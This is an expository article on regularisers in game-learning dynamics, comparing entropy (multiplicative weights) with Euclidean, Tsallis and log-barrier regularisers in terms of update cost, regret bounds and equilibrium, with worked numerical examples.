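# Entropy and other regularisers in game-learning dynamics: update cost, convergence and distance from Nash equilibrium

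## Learning to play a game, and what a regulariser does

Game theory studies situations in which each player's payoff depends on the actions of all the players. The theory of learning in games studies what happens when the same players meet many times and adjust their choices using the payoffs they have seen so far. Most of the standard adjustment rules contain a regulariser, a convex penalty function that keeps a player's next choice from jumping to an extreme. The choice of regulariser affects how much computation a round takes, how many rounds the players need, and whether their play ever settles down. These rules matter in practice because they solve games too large for other methods. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) lists superhuman programs for Go and poker among the products of this kind of self-play.

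### Matrix games and equilibrium

The basic setting is the two-player zero-sum matrix game. The row player picks a row of a matrix A, the column player picks a column at the same time, and the column player pays the row player the entry where the two meet. Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over a player's n actions. The simplex is the set of all such distributions. If the row player uses the mixed strategy x and the column player uses y, the expected payment is xᵀAy, which the row player tries to maximise and the column player tries to minimise.

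One small game will serve as the running example:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 1 |

The row player wants the two choices to match and the column player wants them to differ, so no pair of fixed actions is stable. The row player uses the first row with probability p, and the column player uses the first column with probability q. The row player earns 3q on average from the first row and 1 − q from the second, and these are equal when q = 1/4. The column player pays 3p on average in the first column and 1 − p in the second, and these are equal when p = 1/4. When both probabilities are 1/4, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The expected payment there is 3/4. The row player uses the row containing the 3 only a quarter of the time because using it more often would lead the column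 player to choose the second column.

The value of the game is 3/4. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every matrix game has a value. The row player has a strategy that earns at least this amount against any opponent, and the column player has a strategy that holds any opponent to at most this amount. Linear programming can compute both strategies. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, gave three reasons to learn them by repeated play instead. The player may not know the matrix, the matrix may be too large for linear programming, and a player who adapts may be able to do better than the value against an opponent who plays badly.

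Learning gives approximate answers, so the theory needs a measure of error. The usual one is the duality gap, the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to their best responses:

gap(x, y) = max over rows i of (Ay)ᵢ − min over columns j of (Aᵀx)ⱼ

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose both players in the running example choose their actions with equal probability. The expected payment is 1. The row player could raise it to 3/2 by always using the first row, and the column player could cut it to 1/2 by always using the second column, so the gap is 3/2 − 1/2 = 1.

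### Why low regret leads to equilibrium

Regret is a more modest standard for a learning player than equilibrium. It is the payoff that the best fixed action would have earned over all the rounds, minus the payoff the player obtained. A player can compute it without knowing anything about the opponent's aims. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average regret per round goes to zero.

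In a zero-sum game this is enough to find an equilibrium. Let xₜ and yₜ be the strategies in round t, let x̄ and ȳ be their averages over T rounds, and let v̄ be the average payment. Then:

(row player's regret) / T = maxₓ xᵀAȳ − v̄

(column player's regret) / T = v̄ − min_y x̄ᵀAy

(sum of the two regrets) / T = maxₓ xᵀAȳ − min_y x̄ᵀAy = gap(x̄, ȳ)

The payment v̄ cancels because one player receives what the other pays. If each player's average regret is at most ε, the average strategies have a duality gap of at most 2ε. Freund and Schapire used a version of this argument, with a column player who always best responds, to give a short new proof of the minimax theorem. Orabona (2019) proves the duality gap bound in the textbook *Online Learning* for any payoff that is concave in the maximising player's strategy and convex in the other's, though the last equality then becomes an inequality.

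The argument covers the average iterate, meaning the average of all strategies played, but not the last iterate, the strategy in the final round. Orabona gives an example, in which each player's strategy is a single number, where the averages approach the equilibrium but the strategies themselves never converge. The argument also depends on the game being zero-sum. Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021) recall in *Survival of the strictest* that, in general games, low regret leads only to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This is a much weaker notion, and some of these equilibria consist entirely of actions that are always worse than some other action.

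### Why plain best response jumps

The simplest learning rule is to play the best response to the opponent's last action. In the running example, start both players on their first action. The column player, who has just paid 3, moves to the second column. The row player, now earning 0, moves to the second row. The column player then returns to the first column, the row player returns to the first row, and the four-round cycle repeats. The payments over one cycle are 3, 0, 1 and 0, a total of 4. The row player would have earned 6 by always playing the first row against the same columns, and the column player would have paid 2 by always playing the second column against the same rows. Each player's regret therefore grows by 2 every cycle. Over a cycle, each player's average strategy puts probability 1/2 on each action, and the duality gap of these averages is (2 + 2)/4 = 1 by the averaging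 identity.

Responding to the whole history does not remove the problem. Follow-the-leader picks the action with the highest total payoff so far, and an opponent can exploit it. In Orabona's counterexample, put in terms of payoffs, two actions earn 0.5 and −0.5 in the first round, and their payoffs then alternate between (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Each round reverses the lead, so follow-the-leader loses 1 in every round after the first. An even mix of the two actions would have lost nothing, so regret over T rounds is at least T − 3/2.

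The maximisation causes this problem because payoffs are linear in a player's own mixed strategy, and a linear function on the simplex has its maximum at a corner. A tiny change in the totals can therefore move all the probability from one action to another. *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a regulariser as a penalty that smooths the "hard" arg max. Giannou and colleagues say its practical purpose is to stop the player from committing to one strategy too early. The idea is close to fictitious play, an old idea in economics in which each player best responds to the observed frequencies of the opponent's actions. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* presents the best-known regularised rule as a soft version of fictitious play.

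### Two regularised updates

Let uₜ be the vector of payoffs that a player's actions would have earned in round t. This is Ayₜ for the row player and −Aᵀxₜ for the column player, whose payments count as negative payoffs. Let R be the regulariser and η > 0 the step size. From here on, x is the strategy of whichever player is updating.

Mirror descent trades the latest payoffs against distance from the current strategy:

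xₜ₊₁ = argmax over x in the simplex of { η⟨uₜ, x⟩ − D(x, xₜ) }

The distance D is the Bregman divergence of R, defined by D(x, z) = R(x) − R(z) − ⟨∇R(z), x − z⟩. It is the height of R at x above the tangent plane to R at z. It is zero when x = z and grows as x moves away from z. D(x, z) and D(z, x) usually differ.

Follow the regularised leader (FTRL) repairs follow-the-leader directly. It trades the sum of all past payoffs against the regulariser itself:

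xₜ₊₁ = argmax over x in the simplex of { η⟨u₁ + … + uₜ, x⟩ − R(x) }

Each of these optimisations is a subproblem the player must solve every round. Its difficulty depends on the regulariser R. When R is entropy, the solution has an explicit formula.

In the running example, suppose R is half the sum of squared probabilities and both players start with probability 1/2 on each action. The row player's expected payoffs are 3/2 from the first row and 1/2 from the second, so plain best response would put probability 1 on the first row. One mirror descent step instead raises the first row's probability to 1/2 + η/2, which is 0.55 when η = 0.1. The column player's probability of the first column falls to 0.45 in the same round.

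A small step protects the player against reversals but also delays learning. Orabona's regret bound for mirror descent with a constant step size makes the trade explicit:

regret ≤ D(x*, x₁)/η + ηG²T/(2λ)

Here x* is the fixed comparison strategy, G bounds the size of the payoff vectors, and λ is the minimum curvature of R. The first term is the regret from moving from the starting strategy to x* in small steps, and the second is the regret from overreacting to single rounds. Setting η proportional to 1/√T balances the two terms, so regret grows as √T and the duality gap of the average strategies shrinks as 1/√T. The regulariser affects the bound through D, λ and the norm that measures G, so two regularisers can both give √T regret but with very different constants.

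### Four regularisers

Four regularisers recur in this literature, and Cai and colleagues compare all of them. Each is a sum of one term per action, R(x) = Σᵢ θ(xᵢ), and is smallest at the uniform distribution, where FTRL starts.

| Regulariser | R(x) | Slope of θ as x → 0 | Curvature θ″(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy | Σ xᵢ log xᵢ | −∞ | 1/x |
| Squared Euclidean norm | ½ Σ xᵢ² | 0 | 1 |
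| Negative Tsallis entropy, 0 < β < 1 | (1 − Σ xᵢ^β)/(1 − β) | −∞ | βx^(β−2) |
| Log barrier | −Σ log xᵢ | −∞ | 1/x² |

The four regularisers treat rare actions differently because their curvatures differ. In a small step of mirror descent, an action's probability x changes by roughly η times its payoff advantage divided by θ″(x). If an action has probability 0.01, the Euclidean norm lets that probability change as readily as any other, while entropy scales the change by 0.01, Tsallis entropy with β = 1/2 by 0.002, and the log barrier by 0.0001. As β approaches 1, the Tsallis regulariser becomes negative entropy.

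The regulariser's slope at zero determines whether an action's probability can reach zero. If this slope is infinite, the marginal penalty for lowering a probability eventually outweighs any finite payoff as the probability approaches zero, so every action keeps a positive probability in every round. The Euclidean norm has a finite slope at zero, and its update often sets probabilities to exactly zero.

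This also determines when mirror descent and FTRL are the same algorithm. With a constant step size and a uniform start, they produce identical strategies for the three regularisers whose slope is infinite. With the Euclidean norm, they differ once play reaches the edge of the simplex. Suppose the column player in the running example uses the first column for ten rounds and then switches to the second, while the row player learns with η = 0.1. Under either rule, the row player soon puts probability 1 on the first row. After the switch, mirror descent lowers that probability to 0.95 in one round, because it updates from the current strategy. FTRL uses total payoffs, and the first row is ahead by 30 at the switch. Each new round reduces that lead by 1, so the probability stays at 1 for twenty rounds and falls to 0.95 on the twenty-first.

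### Step size and temperature

So far the regulariser has only limited how far a player moves in one round. It can also be part of the payoffs, with a weight τ called the temperature, and the players then face a different game. The two uses are easy to confuse because the same function often appears in both.

With entropy as the regulariser, write H(x) = −Σ xᵢ log xᵢ. The row player now maximises xᵀAy + τH(x), and the column player minimises xᵀAy − τH(y), so both receive a bonus for randomising. The Nash equilibrium of this altered game satisfies

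xᵢ ∝ exp((Ay)ᵢ/τ) and yⱼ ∝ exp(−(Aᵀx)ⱼ/τ)

The equilibrium of the game with entropy added to the payoffs is the logit quantal response equilibrium (QRE) of the original game. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) credit this concept to McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*. In a logit QRE, each player favours better actions without using them exclusively, and this preference is stronger at lower temperatures. Adding other regularisers to the payoffs also produces regularised equilibria, but only entropy produces the logit QRE.

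In the running example at τ = 1, the row player uses the first row with probability about 0.51 at the QRE, and the column player uses the first column with probability about 0.26. At the Nash equilibrium, both probabilities are 1/4. The difference is due entirely to the temperature, so changing the step size would not remove it.

Sokota and colleagues put both uses into one update, magnetic mirror descent. In its entropy form it reads

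xₜ₊₁ = argmax over x in the simplex of { ⟨uₜ, x⟩ − τ KL(x, ρ) − (1/η) KL(x, xₜ) }

where KL(x, z) = Σ xᵢ log(xᵢ/zᵢ) is the Bregman divergence of negative entropy on the simplex, and ρ is a fixed strategy that they call the magnet. When ρ is uniform, the middle term is the entropy bonus apart from a constant. The two penalties look alike, but they behave differently once play stops moving. At a resting point xₜ₊₁ = xₜ, the last term is zero and so is its gradient, which means that η drops out of the condition for rest. The pull towards the magnet remains. The step size therefore affects how the players travel and whether they arrive, while the temperature and the magnet fix the destination. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, draw the practical consequence: the convergence guarantees for magnetic mirror descent reach only a QRE, so an opponent who best responds can still gain something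 against the final strategy.

FTRL can cause the same confusion because its formula looks like a best response at temperature 1/η, and Lotidis and colleagues note that researchers call the underlying map a "quantal" best response. Dividing the objective by ηt shows that FTRL maximises the average past payoff minus R(x)/(ηt), so the weight on the regulariser shrinks every round. At η = 0.1, this weight falls to 0.01 after a thousand rounds, whereas a temperature in the payoffs stays at the value the players set.

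Which regulariser to use remains an open question, with three main views. Some researchers favour entropy because its update is an explicit formula, so a player never has to solve a subproblem numerically. Others defend the other regularisers, arguing that on the simplex their subproblem reduces to one equation in one unknown, which takes so little computation that the choice should depend on their other properties. A third view is that where strategies have a structure of their own, such as routes through a network or plans for a whole card game, the regulariser should fit that structure.

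## The case for entropy: an update that needs no solver

With entropy, the subproblem in each round of FTRL or mirror descent can be solved by a formula, whereas most other regularisers require a computer to search for the solution. The formula takes one exponential per action, a sum and a division. The resulting rule is known as the multiplicative weights update (MWU) or Hedge, and *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) describes entropy as the "go-to setup" for FTRL. The formula is the main argument for entropy, and the others concern how fast the rule learns and what kind of strategies it produces.

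### From the Lagrangian to the formula

Let sᵢ be the score of action i, meaning the total payoff the action would have earned so far. For a separable regulariser R(x) = Σᵢ θ(xᵢ), FTRL maximises

η Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ − Σᵢ θ(xᵢ), subject to Σᵢ xᵢ = 1 and xᵢ ≥ 0

A Lagrange multiplier λ for the sum constraint gives

L(x, λ) = η Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ − Σᵢ θ(xᵢ) + λ(1 − Σᵢ xᵢ)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to xᵢ is zero for every action with positive probability:

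θ′(xᵢ) = ηsᵢ − λ

Because θ is strictly convex, its slope θ′ is increasing and has an inverse. Call the inverse φ. Then

xᵢ = φ(ηsᵢ − λ), where λ must satisfy Σᵢ φ(ηsᵢ − λ) = 1

*No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) derives this form for all separable regularisers and shows that exactly one λ works. As λ increases, the sum falls continuously from n to 0, so it equals 1 at a single point. If θ has a finite slope at zero, φ is zero for every argument below that slope, which is how the Euclidean norm removes actions.

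The multiplier λ appears inside φ together with each score, so the player has to find λ before computing any of the probabilities. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) points out that subtracting the condition for one action from the condition for another removes λ. This leaves θ′(xᵢ) − θ′(xⱼ) = η(sᵢ − sⱼ), which relates the two probabilities but does not determine their values.

With entropy, θ(x) = x log x and θ′(x) = 1 + log x, so φ(z) = exp(z − 1). Substituting this into the general solution gives

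xᵢ = exp(ηsᵢ − λ − 1) = exp(−λ − 1) · exp(ηsᵢ)

The multiplier has moved outside, into a factor that every action shares. The probabilities must sum to one, so this factor equals 1/Σⱼ exp(ηsⱼ), and

xᵢ = exp(ηsᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηsⱼ)

The exponentials are always positive, so the constraints xᵢ ≥ 0 never bind. The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum.

Take three actions with scores 1, 0.5 and 0, and set η = 1:

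| Action | Score | Exponential of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.506 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.649 | 0.307 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.186 |
| Sum | | 5.367 | 1 (before rounding) |

The multiplier here is log 5.367 − 1, or about 0.68, but the calculation did not use it. An action that scores half a point more than another is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as probable. Score differences can also be recovered from the probabilities. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) states as a general property of this formula that the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Here log(0.506/0.186) gives the gap of 1 between the best and worst actions.

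Mirror descent leads to the same kind of formula. Its penalty is the divergence KL(x, xₜ), so the condition for a maximum becomes log(xᵢ/xₜ,ᵢ) = ηuₜ,ᵢ − λ − 1. The multiplier factors out as before:

xₜ₊₁,ᵢ = xₜ,ᵢ exp(ηuₜ,ᵢ) / Σⱼ xₜ,ⱼ exp(ηuₜ,ⱼ)

*Bandit Learning in Concave N-Person Games* (Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos, 2018) gives this version alongside the Euclidean one, where the player adds the payoffs to the current strategy and projects the result back onto the strategy set. In a zero-sum game, the row player's factors are exp(η(Ay)ᵢ) and the column player's are exp(−η(Aᵀx)ⱼ) (Feng, Piliouras and Wang, 2024, *Prediction Accuracy of Learning in Games*). In the running example, with η = 0.1 and an even start, one step raises the probability of the first row from 0.5 to 0.525 and lowers that of the first column from 0.5 to 0.475. The Euclidean step went twice as far, to 0.55 and 0.45,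 because entropy has twice the curvature of the Euclidean regulariser at probability 1/2.

### Why no other separable regulariser allows division

The derivation relied on one property of the exponential. Subtracting λ from the argument multiplies the value by e^(−λ), whatever the argument was. Suppose some other regulariser had an inverse φ with this property, so that for every shift c there is a factor a(c) with

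φ(z − c) = a(c) φ(z) for every z

The condition need only hold where φ gives probabilities between 0 and 1. If φ were zero at one finite argument, it would be zero at every other argument too, which already excludes the Euclidean norm. For the remaining regularisers, adding a linear term to θ changes nothing on the simplex, so there is no loss in assuming that φ(0) lies strictly between 0 and 1. Setting z = 0 gives a(c) = φ(−c)/φ(0). With q(z) = φ(z)/φ(0), the condition becomes

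q(z + w) = q(z) q(w)

and taking logarithms, with h = log q, turns it into

h(z + w) = h(z) + h(w)

This is Cauchy's functional equation. Its continuous solutions are h(z) = kz, so φ(z) = φ(0)e^(kz). Inverting φ gives θ′(x) = (log x − log φ(0))/k, and integrating gives θ(x) = (1/k) x log x plus a linear term. The linear term adds the same constant to R at every point of the simplex, and the factor 1/k only rescales the step size, so the regulariser is entropy.

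Some condition such as continuity is necessary, because Cauchy's equation also has extremely irregular solutions. *Local Softmax and Global Weights in Non-Boolean Event Structures* (Svozil, 2026) proves the exponential form for any q that is merely measurable or monotone. An inverse slope is always monotone, so the argument needs no extra assumption about the regulariser. *Common probability patterns arise from simple invariances* (2016) uses a shorter calculus argument for probability distributions. If a very small shift ε multiplies a function by 1 − kε at every point, the function's derivative is proportional to the function itself, which is true only of exponentials.

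With Tsallis entropy at β = 1/2, a player who guesses λ wrongly cannot correct the probabilities by dividing them by their sum. The inverse is φ(z) = 1/(2 − z)², so raising z from −2 to −1 multiplies φ by 1.78, while raising it from 0 to 1 multiplies φ by 4. Changing λ therefore changes the ratios between the actions' probabilities as well as their sum, and dividing by the sum does not correct the ratios.

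Svozil considers other rules that normalise by division, of the form g(sᵢ)/Σⱼ g(sⱼ), where g may be a polynomial, a power or a Gaussian distribution function. These are legitimate choice rules, but no regulariser produces them. Adding the same constant to every score raises the FTRL objective equally at every point of the simplex, so it cannot change a regularised update, but it changes the probabilities under any rule in this family unless g is exponential.

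The theorem proves that, among separable regularisers, only entropy has an update that the player can normalise by division. Other updates can still have closed forms. With two actions, the Euclidean step has an explicit formula, and the log barrier needs only the quadratic formula. The theorem also does not address how much work it takes to find λ numerically when no formula exists, and defenders of the other regularisers argue that it takes very little.

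### Computing the update

A player who stores the scores does n additions each round, then computes n exponentials, one sum and n divisions. The player needs no stopping rule, and the only error comes from rounding. In *Clairvoyant Regret Minimization*, Farina, Kroer and colleagues (2022) count such a "linear-time closed-form strategy update" among the attractions of Clairvoyant MWU. In that algorithm, each player updates with a close approximation of the payoffs that will arrive in the same round. The players find the approximation by repeating the update, so the time each update takes is multiplied by the number of repetitions. The paper shows that a number proportional to log t is enough in round t.

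In standard double-precision arithmetic, exp(x) overflows when x exceeds about 709, so a player with scores of 1000, 999.5 and 999 cannot apply the formula directly. Subtracting the largest score first prevents the overflow, because the largest exponential becomes exactly 1. It lowers every score by the same amount, so the strategy does not change. The three scores become 0, −0.5 and −1, their exponentials are 1, 0.607 and 0.368, and the probabilities are again 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186.

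Very small probabilities cause the opposite problem. An exponential below about e^(−745) rounds to zero. A player who stores probabilities and multiplies them every round can then never use that action again, because zero times any factor is zero. Storing logarithms avoids this:

log xᵢ = ηsᵢ − m − log Σⱼ exp(ηsⱼ − m), where m is the largest ηsⱼ

An action with log-probability −2000 has no detectable effect on current play, but the log-probability still records how far behind the action is, so the player can return to it if its payoffs improve. Some games still require very high precision near the edge of the simplex, which affects whether play settles.

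### Regret of order √(T log n)

A cheap update would be of little use if the player learned slowly. The proof that MWU has low regret follows the denominator of its formula. Assume that payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and that η ≤ 1. Let Wₜ = Σᵢ exp(ηsᵢ) after t rounds, so W₀ = n. In one round the sum changes by the factor

Wₜ/Wₜ₋₁ = Σᵢ xₜ,ᵢ exp(ηuₜ,ᵢ) ≤ 1 + η⟨uₜ, xₜ⟩ + η² ≤ exp(η⟨uₜ, xₜ⟩ + η²)

The first inequality uses eᶻ ≤ 1 + z + z² for z between −1 and 1, and the second uses 1 + z ≤ eᶻ. Multiplying over all T rounds gives

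W_T ≤ n · exp(η · payoff obtained + η²T)

The sum is also at least as large as any one of its terms, including the term for the best fixed action:

W_T ≥ exp(η · payoff of the best action)

Combining the two, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

regret ≤ (log n)/η + ηT

With η = √((log n)/T), the bound is 2√(T log n). *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* uses this potential-function argument throughout, but for costs instead of payoffs. With 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 526, or 0.053 per round. Having a million actions raises it only to about 743. If two players have 1,000 actions each, their average strategies have a duality gap of at most about 0.105, by the averaging identity for zero-sum games.

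The factor √T does not favour entropy over its rivals. Orabona proves that for every deterministic algorithm some sequence of payoffs forces regret of order √T, using payoffs that favour one of two strategies at random. What entropy contributes is the slow growth in n, which comes from its curvature. Entropy is 1-strongly convex in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values:

KL(x, z) ≥ ½ (Σᵢ |xᵢ − zᵢ|)²

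This means that the minimum curvature in the previous section's mirror descent bound is 1 and G is the largest single payoff. The divergence from the uniform strategy to any other is at most log n, as Farina and colleagues note, so the bound becomes (log n)/η + ηT/2. The best step size gives √(2T log n), which is slightly smaller than the bound from the direct proof.

With the Euclidean norm, the distance from the uniform strategy is smaller, at most 1/2, but G is the Euclidean length of the payoff vector, which can be as large as √n. The same formula gives √((n − 1)T). For 1,000 actions, the entropy bound is about 3.7√T and the Euclidean bound is about 31.6√T. The entropy bound is smaller only when there are at least four actions. Both bounds are for the worst sequence of payoffs, so the rule with the larger bound may still need fewer rounds in a particular game.

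The same curvature limits how much a player's strategy can change when the scores change. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (2023) notes that the map from scores to strategies is 1-Lipschitz for this pair of norms. If no ηsᵢ changes by more than 0.01, the absolute changes in the probabilities add up to at most 0.01, however many actions there are.

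### Positive probabilities

Under MWU the ratio of two probabilities is exp(η(sᵢ − sⱼ)), so an action that falls behind fades exponentially but never disappears. This makes the theory smoother. In continuous time, the strategies follow the replicator equation, the standard model of natural selection in evolutionary game theory:

ẋᵢ = xᵢ (uᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼuⱼ)

An action's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff advantage over the player's current average. In *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (2017), Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras derive this equation by differentiating the entropy formula. Under the Euclidean norm, the corresponding path has a kink whenever an action enters or leaves the strategy. In *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014), Mertikopoulos and Sandholm note that the projection equation alone is not always enough to tell when the next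 kink will come.

Keeping every action's probability positive is less useful when an action should be dropped. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm show that entropy eliminates dominated actions, those always worse than some alternative, at an exponential rate, while the Euclidean norm eliminates them in finite time. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis find that a learner using the Euclidean norm comes within ε of a best response in time of order 1/ε, but that the time grows faster than 1/ε with regularisers whose slope is infinite at zero, including entropy. An opponent who knows the learner's rule can profit in the meantime. Tsallis entropy and the log barrier also guarantee positive probabilities, so this property is not unique to entropy.

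### Logit choice and softmax

MWU's formula was already familiar in other fields. Economists know it as the logit choice rule, which Mertikopoulos and colleagues trace to McFadden's work on discrete choice. In reinforcement learning it is the softmax policy, and in statistical mechanics it is the Boltzmann distribution, with energies in place of scores. As Svozil recalls, the softmax distribution has the highest entropy of all probability distributions with the same expected score.

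The same exponentials appear in the definition of the quantal response equilibrium, and they remain when the players add an entropy bonus to their payoffs. This shared formula lets researchers move results between fields. But this argument is about convenience and modelling people, and a formula that describes well how people choose may not be a good way to compute an equilibrium.

### Two forms, one algorithm

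The formula also shows why FTRL and mirror descent agree under entropy. Exponentials turn sums into products, so a player can either recompute the strategy from the total scores or multiply the current probabilities by the latest factors. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) calls the two forms "lazy" and "agile" and explains that they coincide because, under entropy, projecting onto the simplex only rescales the weights. The proportions are the same whether the player rescales every round or once at the end.

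Entropy and the Euclidean norm give different results in the earlier example of a column player who switches after ten rounds. At the switch, the first row is ahead by 30, and MWU with η = 0.1 gives it probability 1/(1 + e^(−3)), or about 0.953. One round later the lead is 29 and the probability is 0.948, whichever form the player uses, while the two Euclidean rules gave 0.95 and 1.

Because the two forms are equal, a result about either applies to both, and programmers can choose what to store. This equality favours entropy only over the Euclidean norm, since Tsallis entropy and the log barrier share it.

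### A rule with many discoverers

According to *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, researchers repeatedly discovered the idea in machine learning, optimisation and game theory. Bravo and colleagues trace the whole family of regularised rules to mirror descent, a method for convex optimisation that Nemirovski and Yudin published in 1983. Computer scientists came to the idea through the problem of combining advice. Littlestone's Winnow algorithm used a multiplicative update to learn from examples, and Littlestone and Warmuth generalised it into the weighted majority algorithm.

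In weighted majority, n experts each predict a yes-or-no event, and the algorithm sides with the experts who hold more total weight. It then multiplies the weight of every expert who was wrong by 1 − η. If the best expert makes m mistakes, the algorithm makes at most 2(1 + η)m + 2(log n)/η mistakes. With ten experts, η = 0.1 and a best expert who makes 100 mistakes, the bound is about 266. No deterministic rule can avoid the factor of two, but an algorithm can remove it by choosing an expert at random in proportion to the weights, which is a mixed strategy over the experts.

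Freund and Schapire's Hedge replaced the factor 1 − η with an exponential of the loss, so it could handle any loss within a range. Some later versions, including the main algorithm of *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, use a linear factor instead, 1 + ηu in terms of payoffs. The two factors nearly agree for small steps and give similar regret bounds, but only the exponential solves the entropy subproblem exactly.

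Kivinen and Warmuth's exponentiated gradient algorithm (1997) extended the method from lists of experts to general convex losses by putting the gradient of the loss in the exponent. *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning* (2018) shows that this is the same rule applied to the tangent of each loss at the current point. In game theory, Grigoriadis and Khachiyan used a randomised form of fictitious play to solve zero-sum games efficiently, and *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* identifies it as the multiplicative weights algorithm.

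The early proofs tracked the total weight directly, as in the regret proof above. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) calls that analysis "old-school" and contrasts it with the modern view of exponential weights as FTRL with negative entropy. The modern view changed the proofs little, but it made entropy one of many possible regularisers.

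## The case for other regularisers: one equation to solve per step

The case for other regularisers is that updating without entropy's formula takes little work. The only unknown is the multiplier λ, which a player can usually find in a few passes over the list of scores.

### One unknown instead of n

Because the sum of the probabilities φ(ηsᵢ − λ) falls as λ rises, each trial value tells the player whether to go up or down. The player also knows where to look. The action with the highest score, s_max, has the largest probability, which lies between 1/n and 1. Since θ′(xᵢ) = ηsᵢ − λ for that action, it follows that

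ηs_max − θ′(1) ≤ λ ≤ ηs_max − θ′(1/n)

The table applies this to the three actions from the entropy example, with scores 1, 0.5 and 0 and η = 1. The Tsallis regulariser, with β = 1/2, is −2 Σ √xᵢ, which differs from the earlier definition only by a constant.

| Regulariser | Probability of action i | Interval for λ | Solution λ | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean norm | max(ηsᵢ − λ, 0) | 0 to 0.667 | 0.25 | (0.75, 0.25, 0) |
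| Tsallis entropy, β = 1/2 | 1/(λ − ηsᵢ)² | 2 to 2.732 | 2.367 | (0.535, 0.287, 0.178) |
| Log barrier | 1/(λ − ηsᵢ) | 2 to 4 | 3.555 | (0.391, 0.327, 0.281) |

Entropy gave the strategy (0.506, 0.307, 0.186). The four strategies differ partly because the regularisers are scaled differently. At the uniform distribution over three actions, the curvature θ″ is 1 for the Euclidean norm, 2.6 for Tsallis entropy, 3 for entropy and 9 for the log barrier, so the same η moves the strategy most under the Euclidean norm and least under the log barrier.

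### Euclidean projection: sort, find the threshold, clip

With the Euclidean norm, the player can solve the equation exactly. The update projects a vector v onto the simplex, meaning it picks the point of the simplex closest to v. Under FTRL, v is η times the vector of scores, and under mirror descent it is the current strategy plus η times the latest payoffs. In both cases xᵢ = max(vᵢ − λ, 0), so any action with vᵢ at or below λ gets probability zero.

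If the player knew that exactly k actions survive, λ would follow from simple arithmetic, because the k largest entries minus k times λ must equal 1. The standard algorithm therefore sorts the entries in decreasing order and computes

λₖ = (sum of the k largest entries − 1)/k

for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It keeps the largest k for which the k-th entry is still above λₖ, subtracts that λₖ from every entry and replaces negative results with zero. For the entries 1, 0.5 and 0, the candidates are λ₁ = 0, λ₂ = 0.25 and λ₃ = 0.167. The second entry is above 0.25 but the third is below 0.167, so two actions survive and the strategy is (0.75, 0.25, 0).

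According to *Projection onto the probability simplex* (2013), this method is not iterative. It identifies the surviving actions after at most n simple steps, and most of the computation is the sort, which takes about n log n operations. *Projections onto the canonical simplex with additional linear inequalities* (Adam and Mácha, 2019) reviews several later methods that avoid the full sort. One keeps the entries in a heap, a partly sorted structure, and takes about n + k log n operations when k actions survive. Another adapts quicksort, discarding the part of the list that cannot contain the threshold. A method of this type takes linear time on average but quadratic time in the worst case, according to *Hardware Based Projection onto The Parity Polytope and Probability Simplex* (2016).

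The threshold λ is never more than 1 below the largest entry, so the player can discard every action that trails the largest by more than 1 before sorting. Late in a long run of FTRL, this may leave only a few actions to sort.

Each update can take even less computation when only one score changes per round. *Stochastic First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) stores the entries in a balanced tree with running sums, so that a binary search finds the multiplier in about log n operations. Entropy can use a similar tree, so this saving favours neither entropy nor the other regularisers.

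### Newton's method for Tsallis entropy and the log barrier

For Tsallis entropy with β = 1/2, the player must solve Σᵢ 1/(λ − ηsᵢ)² = 1. No general formula exists, but Newton's method works well. It replaces the curve by its tangent at the current guess and moves to where the tangent reaches the target:

λ ← λ + (Σᵢ xᵢ − 1)/(2 Σᵢ xᵢ^(3/2)), with xᵢ = 1/(λ − ηsᵢ)²

Each pass takes a few additions, multiplications and divisions per action, plus a square root at most. In the example, the left end of the interval is λ = 2:

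| Pass | λ | Sum of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1.694 |
| 1 | 2.244 | 1.173 |
| 2 | 2.353 | 1.018 |
| 3 | 2.3672 | 1.0002 |
| 4 | 2.3674 | 1.00000005 |

The guesses rise towards the solution without overshooting it, because the sum decreases in λ and is convex, so its tangents lie below it. Bisection, which halves the interval at every pass, would need about 25 passes for the same accuracy.

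The log barrier works the same way, with xᵢ = 1/(λ − ηsᵢ) and a denominator of Σᵢ xᵢ² in the Newton step. Starting from λ = 2, five passes give 3.555. In its mirror descent form the update is

1/xₜ₊₁,ᵢ = 1/xₜ,ᵢ + η(λ − uₜ,ᵢ)

*Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (Agarwal, Luo and colleagues, 2016) uses this form, written for losses, and finds λ by a line search between the round's smallest and largest losses. When the form is written for payoffs, λ lies between the smallest and largest payoffs.

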